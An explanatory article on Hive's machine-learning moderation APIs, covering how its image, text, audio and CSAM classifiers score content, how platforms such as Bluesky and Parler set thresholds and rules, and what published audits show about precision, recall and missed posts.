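# Hive's content moderation APIs for images, video, text and audio

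## What Hive's moderation APIs detect and what they return

Hive is a San Francisco company that sells machine-learning models to other businesses, and content moderation is one of its main lines of business. It offers the models through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one company's software send requests to another's. A social network, dating app or game sends Hive a photo, message, video or voice clip that a user has posted, and Hive returns scores for categories such as nudity, weapons, hate symbols, threats and spam. The platform's own rules and staff then determine what happens to the post.

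Platforms automate moderation mainly because users post far more than any staff could check. Recordings take the longest to review, since a moderator can judge a photo at a glance but has to sit through a video. Hive argued in *New and Improved AI Models for Audio Moderation* (2022) that this had left platforms waiting for users to report abuse after the fact. Automation also means fewer employees have to look at gore and abuse all day.

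Kevin Guo and Dmitriy Karpman were studying computer vision at Stanford when they founded Hive in 2014, according to a 2021 article in VentureBeat. They started with consumer apps, ran into moderation problems, and found no existing model that solved them, so they began building one. Other companies heard about it and asked to try it, and by the end of 2017 Hive was selling to businesses.

The models learn from examples labelled by a paid crowd through Hive Work, a smartphone app and website that offers small rewards for tasks such as sorting images or transcribing audio. Hive includes some tasks whose answers it already knows, to catch people who cheat. In November 2018 VentureBeat reported that almost 700,000 contributors in over 30 countries were producing roughly ten million labels a day and that Hive was paying out tens of thousands of dollars a week, which works out to a small fraction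 of a cent per label. Hive's funding announcement, *Series D Funding* (2021), reported 2.5 million contributors and more than 600 million human judgments behind the image model alone. By June 2022 Hive claimed over five million contributors.

In that 2021 announcement, Hive said it had more than 75 moderation customers, including Reddit, the social app Yubo, the livestreaming service Tango, and the random video-chat sites Chatroulette and Omegle. Press reports have also named BeReal, Giphy, Truth Social and Parler as customers. The social network Bluesky uses Hive's scores in its own rules. By December 2024, hundreds of customers were sending billions of pieces of text a month through the text API, according to Hive's *Model Explainability With Text Moderation* (2024).

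### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a model that assigns content to predefined categories and gives each category a score. The scores have no effect until a platform sets a threshold and acts on content that scores at or above it.

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 images, 100 of them harmful. At one threshold it flags 120 images, of which 80 are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of all harmful items that the platform flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.73.

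Suppose the platform raises the threshold and flags only 60 images, 57 of them harmful. Precision rises to 95%, recall falls to 57%, and F1 barely changes, to 0.71, but the difference for users is large. The platform now wrongly flags 3 harmless images instead of 40, and misses 43 harmful ones instead of 20. Which threshold is better depends on whether the images show swimwear or beheadings, and F1 doesn't account for that.

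### Images and video

Hive's image classifier returns many separate results for each picture. As Hive's *Visual Moderation* sets out, the classifier has a large number of model heads, each of which settles one question, such as whether the picture contains a gun. The possible answers are that head's classes. When an image comes in, every head divides a total of 1 among its own classes, and each share is the class's confidence score. Hive illustrates this with a response from two heads, one for guns and one for "NSFW" (not safe for work) content:

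| Head | Class | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW | general_nsfw | 0.90 |
| NSFW | general_suggestive | 0.05 |
| NSFW | general_not_nsfw_not_suggestive | 0.05 |
| Guns | gun_in_hand | 0.88 |
| Guns | animated_gun | 0.04 |
| Guns | gun_not_in_hand | 0.04 |
| Guns | no_gun | 0.04 |

The classifier gives fairly high scores here both for sexually explicit content and for someone holding a gun. This is possible because the two classes belong to different heads, and scores only have to add up to a fixed total within each head. Hive suggests thinking of the heads as separate models run on the same image, some of which overlap in scope.

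A high "no" score in one head does not mean that the image is clean. Hive's *Visual Moderation* guide to sexual content gives the example of an image that scores 0.99 for no_sexual_activity but may still score highly for yes_sex_toy or yes_male_nudity. Similarly, the NSFW head counts an unclothed toddler as clean, while a separate child safety head, still in beta, is meant to flag any shirtless child aged 11 or younger. A platform that checks only the NSFW head would therefore miss images that the child safety head is meant to flag.

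Scores can also change a lot when a user edits a picture. When Hive released a new version of the classifier in June 2022, it showed a nude photo next to a copy in which an overlay hid the explicit parts. The original scored 1.00 for general_nsfw. The copy scored 0.35 for general_nsfw and 0.61 for general_suggestive, both below the 0.9 threshold that Hive suggests as a starting point. A new head for undressed people, trained on 2.6 million labelled images, gave 1.00 for the original and 0.99 for the copy.

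Customers had asked for that distinction, and requests like theirs are one reason the list of classes keeps growing. The June 2022 version had 75 classes in 31 heads. The current documentation lists 125 classes in 54 heads, twelve of them in beta. Hive sorts them into five groups:

| Group | Heads | Examples of what the classes cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 26 | nudity, sexual activity, sex toys, underwear, swimwear |
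| Violence | 10 | guns, knives, blood, nooses, corpses, self-harm, fights |
| Drugs and other vices | 6 | pills, injectables, smoking, alcohol, gambling |
| Hate | 5 | Nazi and Ku Klux Klan symbols, Confederate flag, middle finger |
| Other attributes | 7 | text, QR codes, babies and toddlers, drawings, animation |

The heads cover some categories in much more detail than others. Nearly half concern sexual content, and ten of those deal with particular garments, such as miniskirts and bodysuits. Hive acknowledges that many customers do not moderate on the narrow heads individually, and that combining three broader classes would be enough to catch explicit material. The hate group covers only a few emblems and one gesture, and its class yes_terrorist covers only the ISIS flag.

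Each class has a written definition, which Hive calls its ground truth, and a score measures how well an image fits that definition. Some of the definitions depend on judgement. Visible female nipples make an image general_nsfw, while a shirtless man makes it general_suggestive. A textbook drawing of genitals is also general_nsfw, but a platform that wants to allow such diagrams can use the separate yes_realistic_nsfw class, which excludes them along with classical paintings and sculpture. Hive defines gambling by evidence of betting, so a slot machine always counts, but a card game counts only if money, chips or other tokens are visible.

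Video goes through the same classifier. Hive splits a recording into still frames, scores each frame, and returns the results with timestamps. It samples livestreams at one frame a second unless the customer arranges otherwise, so it can miss anything that appears for less than a second. The head for fights also has to recognise a fight from a single frame, without the movement that would help a human viewer tell punching from dancing.

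The image and text classifiers require an annual contract. Hive steers smaller customers to its vision-language model, a general model that can apply a policy written in ordinary language.

### Text

Hive's *Text Moderation* combines a classifier that interprets whole sentences with a pattern matcher that searches for particular strings. It accepts up to 1,024 characters at a time. The text API uses a different scale, with five heads (sexual, hate, violence, bullying and drugs) that each return a whole-number severity level from 0 (benign) to 3 (most severe). A sixth head, for weapons, is in beta.

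The score for an image class measures the classifier's confidence, so a score of 0.6 means that the classifier is unsure. The severity level for a message measures how bad the content is. A level of 2 means that the classifier has put the message in the second-worst category, but the response doesn't show how confident it was in that choice. A platform can therefore set its threshold for action only at level 1, 2 or 3.

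The level often depends on grammar and context. According to Hive's *Text Moderation* guide to classes, "I will do X" is level 3 in the violence head if X is a serious and realistic act of violence, while "I might do X" and "Someone should do X" are level 2. A neutral news report of a shooting is level 1, and a gamer's boast about 25 kills is level 0. Small changes in wording can also shift the level considerably. For example, "ima kick your ass" is level 1, but "ima kick your teeth in" is level 3 because the second threat is specific and would cause serious injury.

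Level 3 of the hate head covers slurs, calls for violence against a group and support for hateful ideologies. Level 2 covers negative stereotypes and statements such as "homosexuality is a sin", but also messages that criticise a slur while repeating it. A platform that removes everything at level 2 will therefore remove some posts by people who are objecting to abuse. Level 1 includes remarks that a group faces discrimination. The bullying head covers most insults aimed at an individual, with calling someone a profane name at level 3 and swearing at them at level 2.

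Another thirteen heads return only 0 or 3, where 3 means only that the material is present. They include heads for spam, promotions, gibberish, phone numbers, child exploitation, self-harm and threats in schools. Two more, both in beta, detect descriptions of sexual or violent imagery, which helps platforms catch prompts meant for image generators.

The names of the heads can be misleading. "Spam" here means a link, email address or phone number that would take readers elsewhere, with an exemption for popular, reputable sites. Ordinary advertising falls under promotions. The child exploitation head requires explicit context, so the word "young" is not enough, and sexual talk with no mention of age counts as adult. Hive's description of its two self-harm heads is contradictory. It calls the newer one, self-harm intent, the broader of the two, but also says the older head flags everything the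 newer one flags and more, which would make the newer one narrower. A customer who wants to rely on either should test both.

The pattern matcher returns the exact string it found and its position in the message. It covers profanity and personal data, including email and postal addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and US social security numbers. In the sample response in Hive's *Text Moderation* reference pages, a phone number appears twice, as a score of 3 from the phone-number head and as a string of digits with its location. A separate field lists any links. Hive also checks messages against keyword and web-address lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that works to stop child sexual abuse online.

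Customers can add their own word lists and set the matcher to treat "$" as "s" or "0" as "o". They can also have it search inside longer words, which is more likely to produce false matches. In Hive's sample, a customer's list of bad words matches "HIV" inside the web address thehive.ai.

How much of this works depends on the language. Hive lists 31, and only English has all nineteen heads:

| Text head | Languages covered, including beta |
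|---|---|
| Sexual, violence, bullying | 31 |
| Hate | 20 |
| Drugs | 9 |
| Child exploitation | 1 (English) |

The API returns −1 for any head that does not support a message's language. Thai, Ukrainian, Vietnamese and Greek are among the languages the hate head does not support. A rule such as "remove anything at level 2 or above" lets a −1 through just as it does a 0, so the platform has to treat −1 as "not checked" and send the message somewhere else.

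Customers also wanted to know why a message had received its level, especially in languages their moderators could not read. In December 2024 Hive released a separate API that generates explanations. According to Hive's *Text Moderation Explanations*, the customer submits the message, one of four classes (sexual, hate, violence or bullying) and the level the classifier assigned, and receives a written explanation. The API works in eight languages. Hive made the model by fine-tuning its text classifier on examples labelled by native speakers. Because the level is part of the request, the explanation justifies a level already assigned and may not match how the classifier chose it. It can help a moderator who does not read Hindi understand what is at issue in a message, but it is weak evidence that the level was right.

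### Speech, sound and text inside images

According to Hive's *Audio Moderation & Speech to Text*, one model transcribes speech and the text classifier then scores the transcript for sexual content, violence, hate and bullying in nine languages. Hive also transcribes Italian but does not list it for moderation. The response includes a severity level from 0 to 3 for each sentence, with start and end times, and a confidence score for each transcribed word.

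Transcription is the weak point, because the text classifier receives only the words that the transcription model produces. Hive's *Speech Moderation* gives an example in which the transcript of a 33-second clip opens "And so the Woy Thing bot is that". The confidence score for the first word is 0.24, and the levels are 0 throughout. Those zeros may well be right, but a zero is less reliable when the transcript is garbled, and a platform has to check the word scores to see whether it is. Transcription also loses tone of voice, so the classifier receives the same sentence whether the speaker was joking or shouting.

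Hive has a separate, much smaller product for detecting sounds other than words. In 2022 Hive described a model that could detect explicit noises, shouting, and repetitive or abrasive sounds. As of September 2025, the documentation listed only one available class, sexual noises, and still listed shouting as due in the last quarter of 2024.

Text inside images follows the same two-step pattern. The image classifier can detect that a picture contains writing, but not what the writing means. Hive's *OCR Moderation* uses optical character recognition to extract the words, then passes them to the text classifier and pattern matcher. It handles twelve languages and emojis, and works best on images with 150 words or fewer. It is typically used to catch hateful memes and profile pictures with a phone number written across them. Both classifiers are likely to miss a meme that is offensive only when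 its picture and caption are combined, because neither processes the two together.

### Child sexual abuse material

For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), Hive relies on technology from Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools against child abuse. The API described in Hive's *CSAM Detection* first computes a hash of the file, a digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known material. The database holds more than 57 million hashes, according to Hive's *Protect your platform with CSAM Detection*, and some still match after a user has altered the image. A classifier runs only if there is no match, to catch material that nobody has catalogued yet. It returns scores for CSAM, pornography without children, and everything else, which sum to 1.

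Hive added the classifier in November 2024. It said that it converts each file to a list of numbers, permanently deletes the original and classifies the numbers, so that no such material stays on its servers. Customers can report what they find to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children from Hive's moderation dashboard. Hive has since added a Thorn classifier for text, with classes that include sextortion and attempts to gain access to children. Thorn (2026) reported that Hive had announced the integration of Thorn's grooming detection in the first half of 2026.

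## How platforms turn Hive's scores into moderation decisions

Some platforms, such as Bluesky, write their own code to turn Hive's scores into decisions, and others use a tool that Hive sells. The steps are similar in both cases. The platform sends the upload to Hive, compares the scores with its own rules, and removes the post, labels it, passes it to a moderator or leaves it alone. The user may appeal the decision.

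### Sending an upload to Hive

Hive runs two versions of its API. V3 is for developers who want to try the models, and it allows 100 requests a day unless Hive agrees to raise the limit. V2 is for enterprise customers, and visual moderation requires an annual contract. Both versions return the same class names and scores, so a developer can write rules against the test version and keep them after signing a contract. But if one image in a hundred is harmful, a developer testing 100 images a day will see only about one harmful image a day.

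A platform can request results immediately or later. For immediate results, it sends the file or a link to it and waits for the reply. For later results, according to Hive's *Async Task Request*, Hive acknowledges the upload, gives it an ID and closes the connection, then sends the results to a web address the platform has chosen. Hive recommends this for large batches and for long videos or audio clips. A platform can also use one request to run several models on the same video, covering its images, soundtrack and on-screen text.

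The platform also has to choose whether to publish a post before Hive has checked it. Ably, which provides chat software to other companies, offers both options. In the set-up that Ably's *Hive dashboard* covers, Hive checks each message after it appears, so users can see an abusive message until a rule deletes it. Ably describes automatic deletion as near-instantaneous. The alternative is to hold every message until the model approves it, which also delays harmless messages.

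### The Moderation Dashboard

A platform that doesn't want to build its own rule engine can pay extra for the Moderation Dashboard, a web interface that Hive sells by the seat. According to Hive's *Moderation Dashboard*, the platform sends posts to the Dashboard and gets back a list of the rules each post triggered, so it doesn't have to process the scores itself. Administrators can change the rules and thresholds, while ordinary moderators can only work through the feeds of posts and users and manage the spam lists.

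Thresholds in the Dashboard sort posts into categories, and rules attach actions to those categories. Hive's *Customize Thresholds for Model Classifications* explains that a customer can require a post to meet several score conditions at once or any one of several. By default, images that score between 0.7 and 0.9 on certain classes are treated as uncertain and need human review. Text at levels 1 and 2 also calls for review by default, and level 3 triggers moderation. The text default could fill a review queue quickly, since Hive puts even a neutral news report of a shooting at level 1.

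Hive's *Defining Moderation Rules* gives examples such as deleting any post in the NSFW category, age-restricting suggestive posts, and sending uncertain ones to a moderator. Rules can also depend on a user's history, such as whether they have made more than 50 suggestive or NSFW posts in 90 days. The order of the rules matters because a customer can set the Dashboard to stop at the first match.

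Hive's *Moderation Dashboard Quickstart Part 2* uses test images to show how moderation works for an imaginary gaming platform that bans pictures of real guns but allows animated ones. The platform automatically deletes images when the classifier is confident that a gun is real, and sends them to a moderator when it is less confident. The platform also wants a moderator to check animated guns, in case a real one is among them.

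The first test image, of an animated gun, triggers no action because animated_gun is not one of the Dashboard's default violence classes. The customer adds a condition that sends an image to review if it scores 0.6 or more for animated_gun. A second test image scores 1.0 and goes into the review feed, and nothing happens to the post until a moderator looks at it. Under this policy, the moderator should allow it. If the moderator chooses "Delete Post" instead, the Dashboard notifies the platform's server, which then has to delete the post.

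A rule that checks each class separately can miss a gun when the score is split between two gun classes. Suppose an image scores 0.50 for gun_in_hand, 0.45 for gun_not_in_hand and 0.05 for no_gun. Neither gun class reaches 0.7, so the platform neither deletes nor reviews the image, even though its scores for a real gun total 0.95. A rule based on a low no_gun score would catch it.

Users can contest any action, whether a rule triggered it or a moderator took it. According to Hive's *Handle Appeals*, people who reported a post or account can appeal, as can those whose posts or accounts the platform acted on. The platform forwards the appeal with the user's reason, such as "This content was flagged incorrectly. It is educational material," the sample in Hive's *Create an Appeal*. A moderator then sees the post next to that reason and upholds or overturns the decision. The Dashboard keeps posts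 for a month at most, so the platform has to resend anything older. Hive presents the feature as a way to comply with the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires online platforms to offer appeals.

### Choosing a threshold

Hive suggests flagging an image when a class scores above 0.90, then adjusting that threshold after analyzing the platform's own content in its natural proportions. A platform can have people judge a random sample of posts against its policy, run the classifier on the same posts, and count how many harmful and harmless ones each threshold would flag.

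The sample has to be random because precision depends on prevalence, the share of all content that is harmful. Suppose a threshold of 0.90 flags 90% of harmful images and 1% of harmless ones. In a test set of 10,000 images, half of them harmful, it flags 4,500 harmful images and 50 harmless ones, so precision is 99%. On a platform where only 100 of 10,000 images are harmful, it flags 90 harmful images and 99 harmless ones, so precision is 48%.

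Platforms can also combine classes to make exceptions. Hive gives the example of a platform that accepts swimwear but wants to flag other suggestive images. The class general_suggestive includes swimwear, so a threshold on that class alone would flag ordinary beach photos. Instead, the platform allows an image that scores above 0.9 on both general_suggestive and yes_female_swimwear, and flags any other image that scores above 0.9 on general_suggestive. Here is the rule applied to four images with invented scores:

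| Image | general_suggestive | yes_female_swimwear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a bikini | 0.96 | 0.97 | Allow |
| Woman in lingerie | 0.95 | 0.04 | Flag |
| Woman in a bikini, badly lit | 0.94 | 0.82 | Flag |
| Man in swimming trunks | 0.95 | 0.01 | Flag |

The platform probably did not want to flag the badly lit bikini photo, and might lower its swimwear threshold to let such images through. Hive also counts shirtless men, like the man in trunks, as suggestive, but yes_female_swimwear covers only women. A platform that wants to treat men and women in swimwear alike therefore needs another exception, using yes_male_shirtless.

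The exception can also be too permissive. It would allow a photo of one woman in a bikini and another in lingerie if the photo scored above 0.9 on both classes. Nudity needs a separate rule because general_nsfw and general_suggestive share a head, so an image cannot score above 0.9 on both.

### Bluesky's rules

Bluesky is a useful example because it publishes its labels and has published a version of its rules. According to its 2025 transparency report (Bluesky, 2026), it sends every uploaded image and video to Hive and automatically matches the results to its own labels. Users made 235 million posts with media in 2025.

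When Bluesky opened its labelling system to outside developers, it explained that its app reads a post's labels and then hides, blurs or shows the content according to settings that users can change. A label doesn't normally remove the post. By default, the app hides posts labelled "porn", puts a warning on those labelled "sexual" and shows those labelled "nudity".

Automod, Bluesky's open-source rule engine, turns Hive's scores into those labels. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) counted 128 classes in Hive's responses and found that Automod reads 16 of them. It applies the "porn" label when yes_sexual_activity scores 0.90 or more, and "self-harm" when yes_self_harm scores 0.96 or more. The threshold for the male and female underwear classes is 0.98.

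Automod checks for "porn" first, then "sexual", then "nudity". The order matters because a picture of people having sex will often score highly for nudity too. Checking for "porn" first means that the app hides the picture by default instead of showing it as nudity.

The other 112 classes have no effect, however high they score. They include general_suggestive and yes_female_swimwear. Because no rule flags swimwear, Bluesky doesn't need Hive's swimwear exception, but other suggestive images can get through as well. The thresholds are also all-or-nothing. As Singh and colleagues point out, Automod treats a yes_sexual_activity score of 0.89 the same as a score of 0.10, whereas a platform using the Dashboard could send content scoring 0.89 to a moderator.

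The published code does send one kind of result to people. If an account is less than two days old and its profile gets a "sexual" result, Automod reports the profile for review instead of labelling it. A code comment marks this as an experiment. That comment appears in a fork, a separately modified copy, on the code-hosting site Tangled, but a listing on the software directory pkg.go.dev confirms that the labelling function comes from Bluesky's own code.

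Bluesky published its rules in April 2024 and may have changed them since. To test whether the rules still matched Bluesky's decisions, Singh and colleagues took 336 images that Bluesky had labelled, ran them through Hive, and applied the published rules to the scores. The rules flagged 311 of the images (93%), so they were still a good approximation for images that Bluesky labels. The test was small because the researchers had only developer access to Hive, which limited them to 100 requests a day.

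### What Bluesky automates and what it leaves to people

Automated systems applied 95% of the 16.49 million labels that Bluesky added in 2025. For each label, the table shows the share that people applied (from Bluesky's report) and the median time between a post and its label (from Singh and colleagues). Bluesky's report calls the "porn" label "adult" and the "sexual" label "suggestive".

| Label | Applied by hand | Median delay | Default in the app |
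|---|---|---|---|
| porn | 1% | 5.5 seconds | Hide |
| sexual | 3% | 6.2 seconds | Warn |
| graphic-media | 3% | 4.9 seconds | Warn |
| self-harm | 8% | 10.2 seconds | Warn |
| nudity | 18% | 8.1 seconds | Show |
| rude | 100% | 8.4 days | Hide |
| threat | 100% | 10.8 days | Hide |
| intolerant | 100% | 13.0 days | Warn |
| sexual-figurative | 0% | 10.8 days | Show |

The 5.5-second median for "porn" comes from the paper's table of delays, while its introduction gives 7.1 seconds. Both are too fast for human review. But one in twenty "nudity" labels took 32 days or more, which fits with people having applied a relatively large share of them.

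Moderators mostly look at posts that users have reported, so the 8.4 days for "rude" include the time before anyone reports a post and the wait in the queue, as well as the review itself. Bluesky also started 2025 with a backlog after a surge of new users in November 2024.

Whether software or a person moderates a post largely depends on the type of content. Bluesky sends images and videos to Hive, but 91% of the "rude" posts in Singh and colleagues' data contain only text, and 96% are replies, whose tone depends on the post they answer. Hive's text classifier could score these posts within seconds, but Bluesky says that judging harassment and hate speech requires understanding context and culture in a way that automation cannot.

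Bluesky mostly applied the label "sexual-figurative", which covers erotic art, after users appealed and the art turned out to have been put in the wrong category by the automated system. Singh and colleagues found this in Bluesky's report for 2024. It explains why the labels took a median of 10.8 days to apply, even though Bluesky's report records none as applied by people.

A person reviews every appeal. In 2025, 267,509 users filed at least one, and most appeals challenged automated labels on posts. Singh and colleagues counted 206,724 reversals of post labels. The median time from posting to reversal was 21 hours for "self-harm", 1.5 days for "graphic-media" and 3.4 days for "sexual". Those labels usually appear within seconds, so a wrongly labelled post can spend its first day or more behind a warning, when most people would probably have seen it.

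### Parler's two versions

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, handled the same Hive flag differently on different devices. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, which some users had encouraged on Parler. The company hired Hive on January 18. Parler returned to Apple's App Store on May 17, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Social app Parler is cracking down on hate speech* (2021).

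Parler previously relied on volunteer jurors to rule on posts that users reported. Under the new system, every post went through Hive's models, and Parler decided what they should look for. The models passed more than 99.5% of posts as safe. The rest went to human moderators whom Hive also supplied, more than 1,000 of them for Parler alone.

Parler removed posts flagged as incitement for everyone. It hid posts flagged as hate, which included racial slurs, only from iPhone users. On Android phones and the web, users could click through a warning to read them. This difference between devices came entirely from Apple's terms, not from the classifier's confidence or the severity of the post. Apple had made a ban on hate speech a condition of Parler's return to the App Store, and Parler was still pressing Apple to allow the click-through on iPhones. Amy Peikoff, Parler's policy chief, said the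 iPhone version could be called "Parler Lite or Parler PG".

One of Peikoff's own posts was also covered up after Hive flagged it for nudity. It was a picture of a favourite sculpture of naked figures. The flag may have resulted from the class Parler chose rather than a classifier mistake, since only some of Hive's current nudity classes make an exception for sculpture.

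## How accurate and how biased the classifiers are

When a platform wrongly flags a post, Hive's classifier may have misread the content, or the platform may have chosen a class or threshold that doesn't fit its policy. Hive ran its own benchmarks, which test only the classifier. The most detailed outside evidence is the Bluesky audit by Singh and colleagues, which tests the classifier and Bluesky's rules together.

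### Hive's image benchmarks

Hive published its main comparison with rivals on March 2, 2020. In Hive's *Updated Best-in-Class Automated Content Moderation Model* (2020), the company describes a study with its client Reddit. Hive ran 15,000 randomly selected images through its own new model and through Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud's Vision API. It then compared their precision at 90% recall:

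| Content | Hive's precision | Rivals' precision | Hive's claimed reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW | 99% | 68–78% | 22 to 32 times |
| Guns | 90% | about 8% | 9.2 times |
| Knives | 89% | about 13% | 7.9 times |
| Blood | 80% | 4–8% | 4.6 to 4.8 times |

The last column compares the shares of flagged images that were wrongly flagged. For knives, the share was 0.87 (1 − 0.13) for the rivals and 0.11 (1 − 0.89) for Hive, a ratio of 7.9. The gap in false alarms per knife found is much larger. For every 100 knives found, Hive's model wrongly flagged about 12 other images and the rivals about 670, or 54 times as many.

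Some of that gap may come from differences in how the models define their categories. The new model separated kitchen knives from threatening ones, and animated guns from real ones. If the test counted only threatening knives as correct, a rival that flagged every knife would have scored badly even if it recognised knives perfectly. Hive did not explain how it matched its rivals' categories to its own, who judged the images, or how many of the 15,000 showed a knife.

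That last number matters because precision falls as harmful content gets rarer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of the test images showed knives. In 10,000 images, the classifier would find 900 of the 1,000 knives, and a precision of 89% would mean 111 false alarms among the other 9,000 images, a false positive rate of 1.24%. The same classifier would do much worse on a platform where knives are rarer:

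| Images with knives | Knives found per 10,000 images | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 111 | 89% |
| 1% | 90 | 122 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 123 | 7% |

Knives probably appeared in less than 10% of the images in Hive's test. Flagging images at random gives a precision equal to the prevalence, so at 10% the rivals' precision of 13% would be barely better than chance. If the images came from Reddit in their natural proportions, Hive's precision could be close to 89% on a similar platform too. But the test would then have included only 150 images of knives at a prevalence of 1%, or 15 at 0.1%.

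Hive also claimed 97% accuracy for NSFW content and 95% for violence, compared with about 80% for typical outsourced moderators and 93% for one of its own annotators. Accuracy is the share of all images classified correctly, so it is a poor measure of how well a model detects harmful images when they are rare. If 1% of images are harmful, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

Hive improved its accuracy partly by correcting human labels. It rechecked images where the model and the labellers disagreed, and in some sets up to 25% of those disagreements were labelling mistakes. But this check misses images that the model and the labellers both got wrong, so measuring accuracy against the corrected labels may overstate it.

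In June 2020, Hive (2020) claimed that its models for hate symbols typically had a recall above 98% and a false positive rate below 0.1%. It did not describe how it measured these rates. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, most flagged images can be false alarms if the symbol is rare. If one image in 10,000 shows a swastika, a million images include 100 that do. A classifier with 98% recall would find 98 of these and wrongly flag about 1,000 other images.

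All of these figures are for models that Hive has since replaced. Hive (2024) compared the F1 scores of its newer vision-language model only with those of Llama 3.2, the general model it had fine-tuned to make it. Hive ran the test on its own images and warned that results might vary on other data.

### How often Bluesky's labels are right

Singh and colleagues took 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled in 2025, split almost evenly among nine labels, and another 1,000 posts at random. Two of the researchers judged whether each post was safe under Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 91% of the posts.

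Overall precision was 0.837. For the five labels that Bluesky mostly automates, it was 0.903:

| Label | Posts judged unsafe, out of 111 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| porn | 111 | 1.000 |
| nudity | 104 | 0.937 |
| self-harm | 102 | 0.919 |
| sexual | 95 | 0.856 |
| graphic-media | 89 | 0.802 |

The 0.903 precision figure gives each label equal weight, but Bluesky applies "porn" far more often than the others. Precision is about 0.96 when each label is weighted by how often it appeared in the researchers' 2025 data.

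The estimates are rough because they are based on 111 posts per label. Finding no errors in 111 "porn" posts is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. For "graphic-media", plausible values for the true precision range from about 72% to 87% (the 95% confidence interval).

The test was also lenient, because it counted a label as correct if the post was unsafe in any way. A "porn" label on a picture of someone in underwear would count as correct if the researchers thought the picture was "sexual", even though Bluesky's app hides "porn" posts by default and only puts a warning on "sexual" ones.

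Precision was lower for the other four labels, at 0.755, and only 0.509 for "rude", which human moderators apply. Nearly all the "rude" posts were replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the posts they answered. Bluesky's moderators may have seen those posts, so the lower precision doesn't show that Hive is more accurate than the moderators.

The researchers looked at 50 of the labelled posts they had judged safe and found film stills, pop album covers and body art that resembled self-harm. Some of these may fit Hive's definitions, since a bloody film still does show blood. A platform that wants to allow such images needs a rule for fiction.

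Bluesky made a clearer mistake when it applied its self-harm label to posts of an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back. People had posted the photograph to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery. Singh and colleagues found these posts in a cluster of similar ones, which must have contained at least 139 posts because that was the minimum cluster size they set for the label.

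Hive's self-harm class covers cutting or burning oneself and methods of suicide, so scars that someone else inflicted don't belong in it. If software applied the labels, as it does for 92% of self-harm labels, Hive's classifier most likely gave the photograph a very high score. Bluesky's published threshold is 0.96, so raising it slightly might not have prevented the labels.

### How much Bluesky misses

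The researchers judged 27 of the 1,000 random posts to be harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 22%. All six labels were correct.

That figure is a poor measure of Hive's classifier, because 17 of the 27 posts belonged to categories that Bluesky mostly leaves to people. Bluesky had labelled none of those 17. The other ten contained the kinds of harm that automation is meant to catch, and Bluesky had caught six of them, a recall of 60%.

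Ten posts are far too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% confidence interval for six out of ten runs from about 31% to 83%. Narrowing it to ten percentage points either way would take about 92 such posts. At one such post per hundred, the researchers would have had to judge around 9,200 random posts to find that many.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by an overlapping team, lists an overall recall of 12% for Bluesky on random posts, although the benchmark's own flagging rates imply 22%.

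### Whose mistakes they are

To find out why the automated system misses harmful images, Singh and colleagues looked for more examples. For each of the 336 labelled images they had used to check Bluesky's published rules, they searched 40 million posts from March to June 2025 for the most similar image post that Bluesky had not labelled. They then ran these 336 unlabelled images through Hive and applied the published rules to the scores.

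The rules flagged 47 of the lookalikes. Two annotators judged the remaining 289 and found 36 harmful posts, which fell into two groups:

| What Hive returned | Posts |
|---|---|
| A score from 0.55 up to the threshold on a class that Bluesky's rules use | 22 |
| No such score, but 0.80 or more on a class that the rules ignore | 14 |

Bluesky's choice of classes explains the 14 posts in the second group. All of them scored highly for general_suggestive, seven for yes_cleavage and two for yes_male_shirtless. Hive's classifier had detected the content, but Bluesky had no rule that used those classes. This may have been deliberate. The annotators considered the images unsafe, but a platform can reasonably decide that cleavage doesn't need a warning.

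Responsibility for the other 22 is mixed, partly because "near miss" covers a wide range of scores. On the two underwear classes, the typical near miss scored 0.90 or 0.91, which is about the threshold Hive suggests customers start with, but Bluesky had set its threshold at 0.98. On yes_self_harm, the typical near miss looks more like a weakness in the classifier, because it scored about 0.75 and Bluesky would have missed it even at Hive's suggested threshold of 0.90.

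Lower thresholds would have caught more of the 22, but they might also have flagged some of the 253 lookalikes that the annotators considered safe. Singh and colleagues do not report how many of the lookalikes scored in the same range as the 22, so their results can't show whether Bluesky's thresholds are too high.

Hive's classifier gave each of the 36 missed posts a score of at least 0.55 on some relevant class. But the researchers searched for images similar to ones Bluesky had already labelled, so they were unlikely to find kinds of harmful image that the classifier doesn't recognise at all. For the same reason, the 36 misses in 336 posts don't give a miss rate for Bluesky as a whole.

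The test also relied on Bluesky's April 2024 rules and on the developer version of Hive's API instead of the enterprise one. Singh and colleagues suggest that the difference between versions may explain why the rules missed some of the 336 images that Bluesky had labelled. Bluesky had not labelled the 47 lookalikes that the rules flagged, so its live system may differ from the researchers' copy.

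### Text and audio

There is much less evidence on text. Hive's *New and Improved AI Models for Audio Moderation* (2022) reports a balanced accuracy of about 95% and a false positive rate of 3% for the most severe hate speech, on Hive's own validation data. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless messages that the classifier doesn't flag. That share is 97% here, so recall must be about 93%.

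If 1% of messages contained severe hate speech, then in every 10,000 messages the classifier would find 93 of the 100 hateful ones and wrongly flag 297 harmless ones. About a quarter of its flags would be right. Hive gives no equivalent figures for messages at levels 1 and 2, which the Moderation Dashboard sends to human reviewers by default.

Hive's documentation describes the text models as robust to misspellings, swapped characters and other attempts to evade them, and says Hive has tested them for this, but gives no test results.

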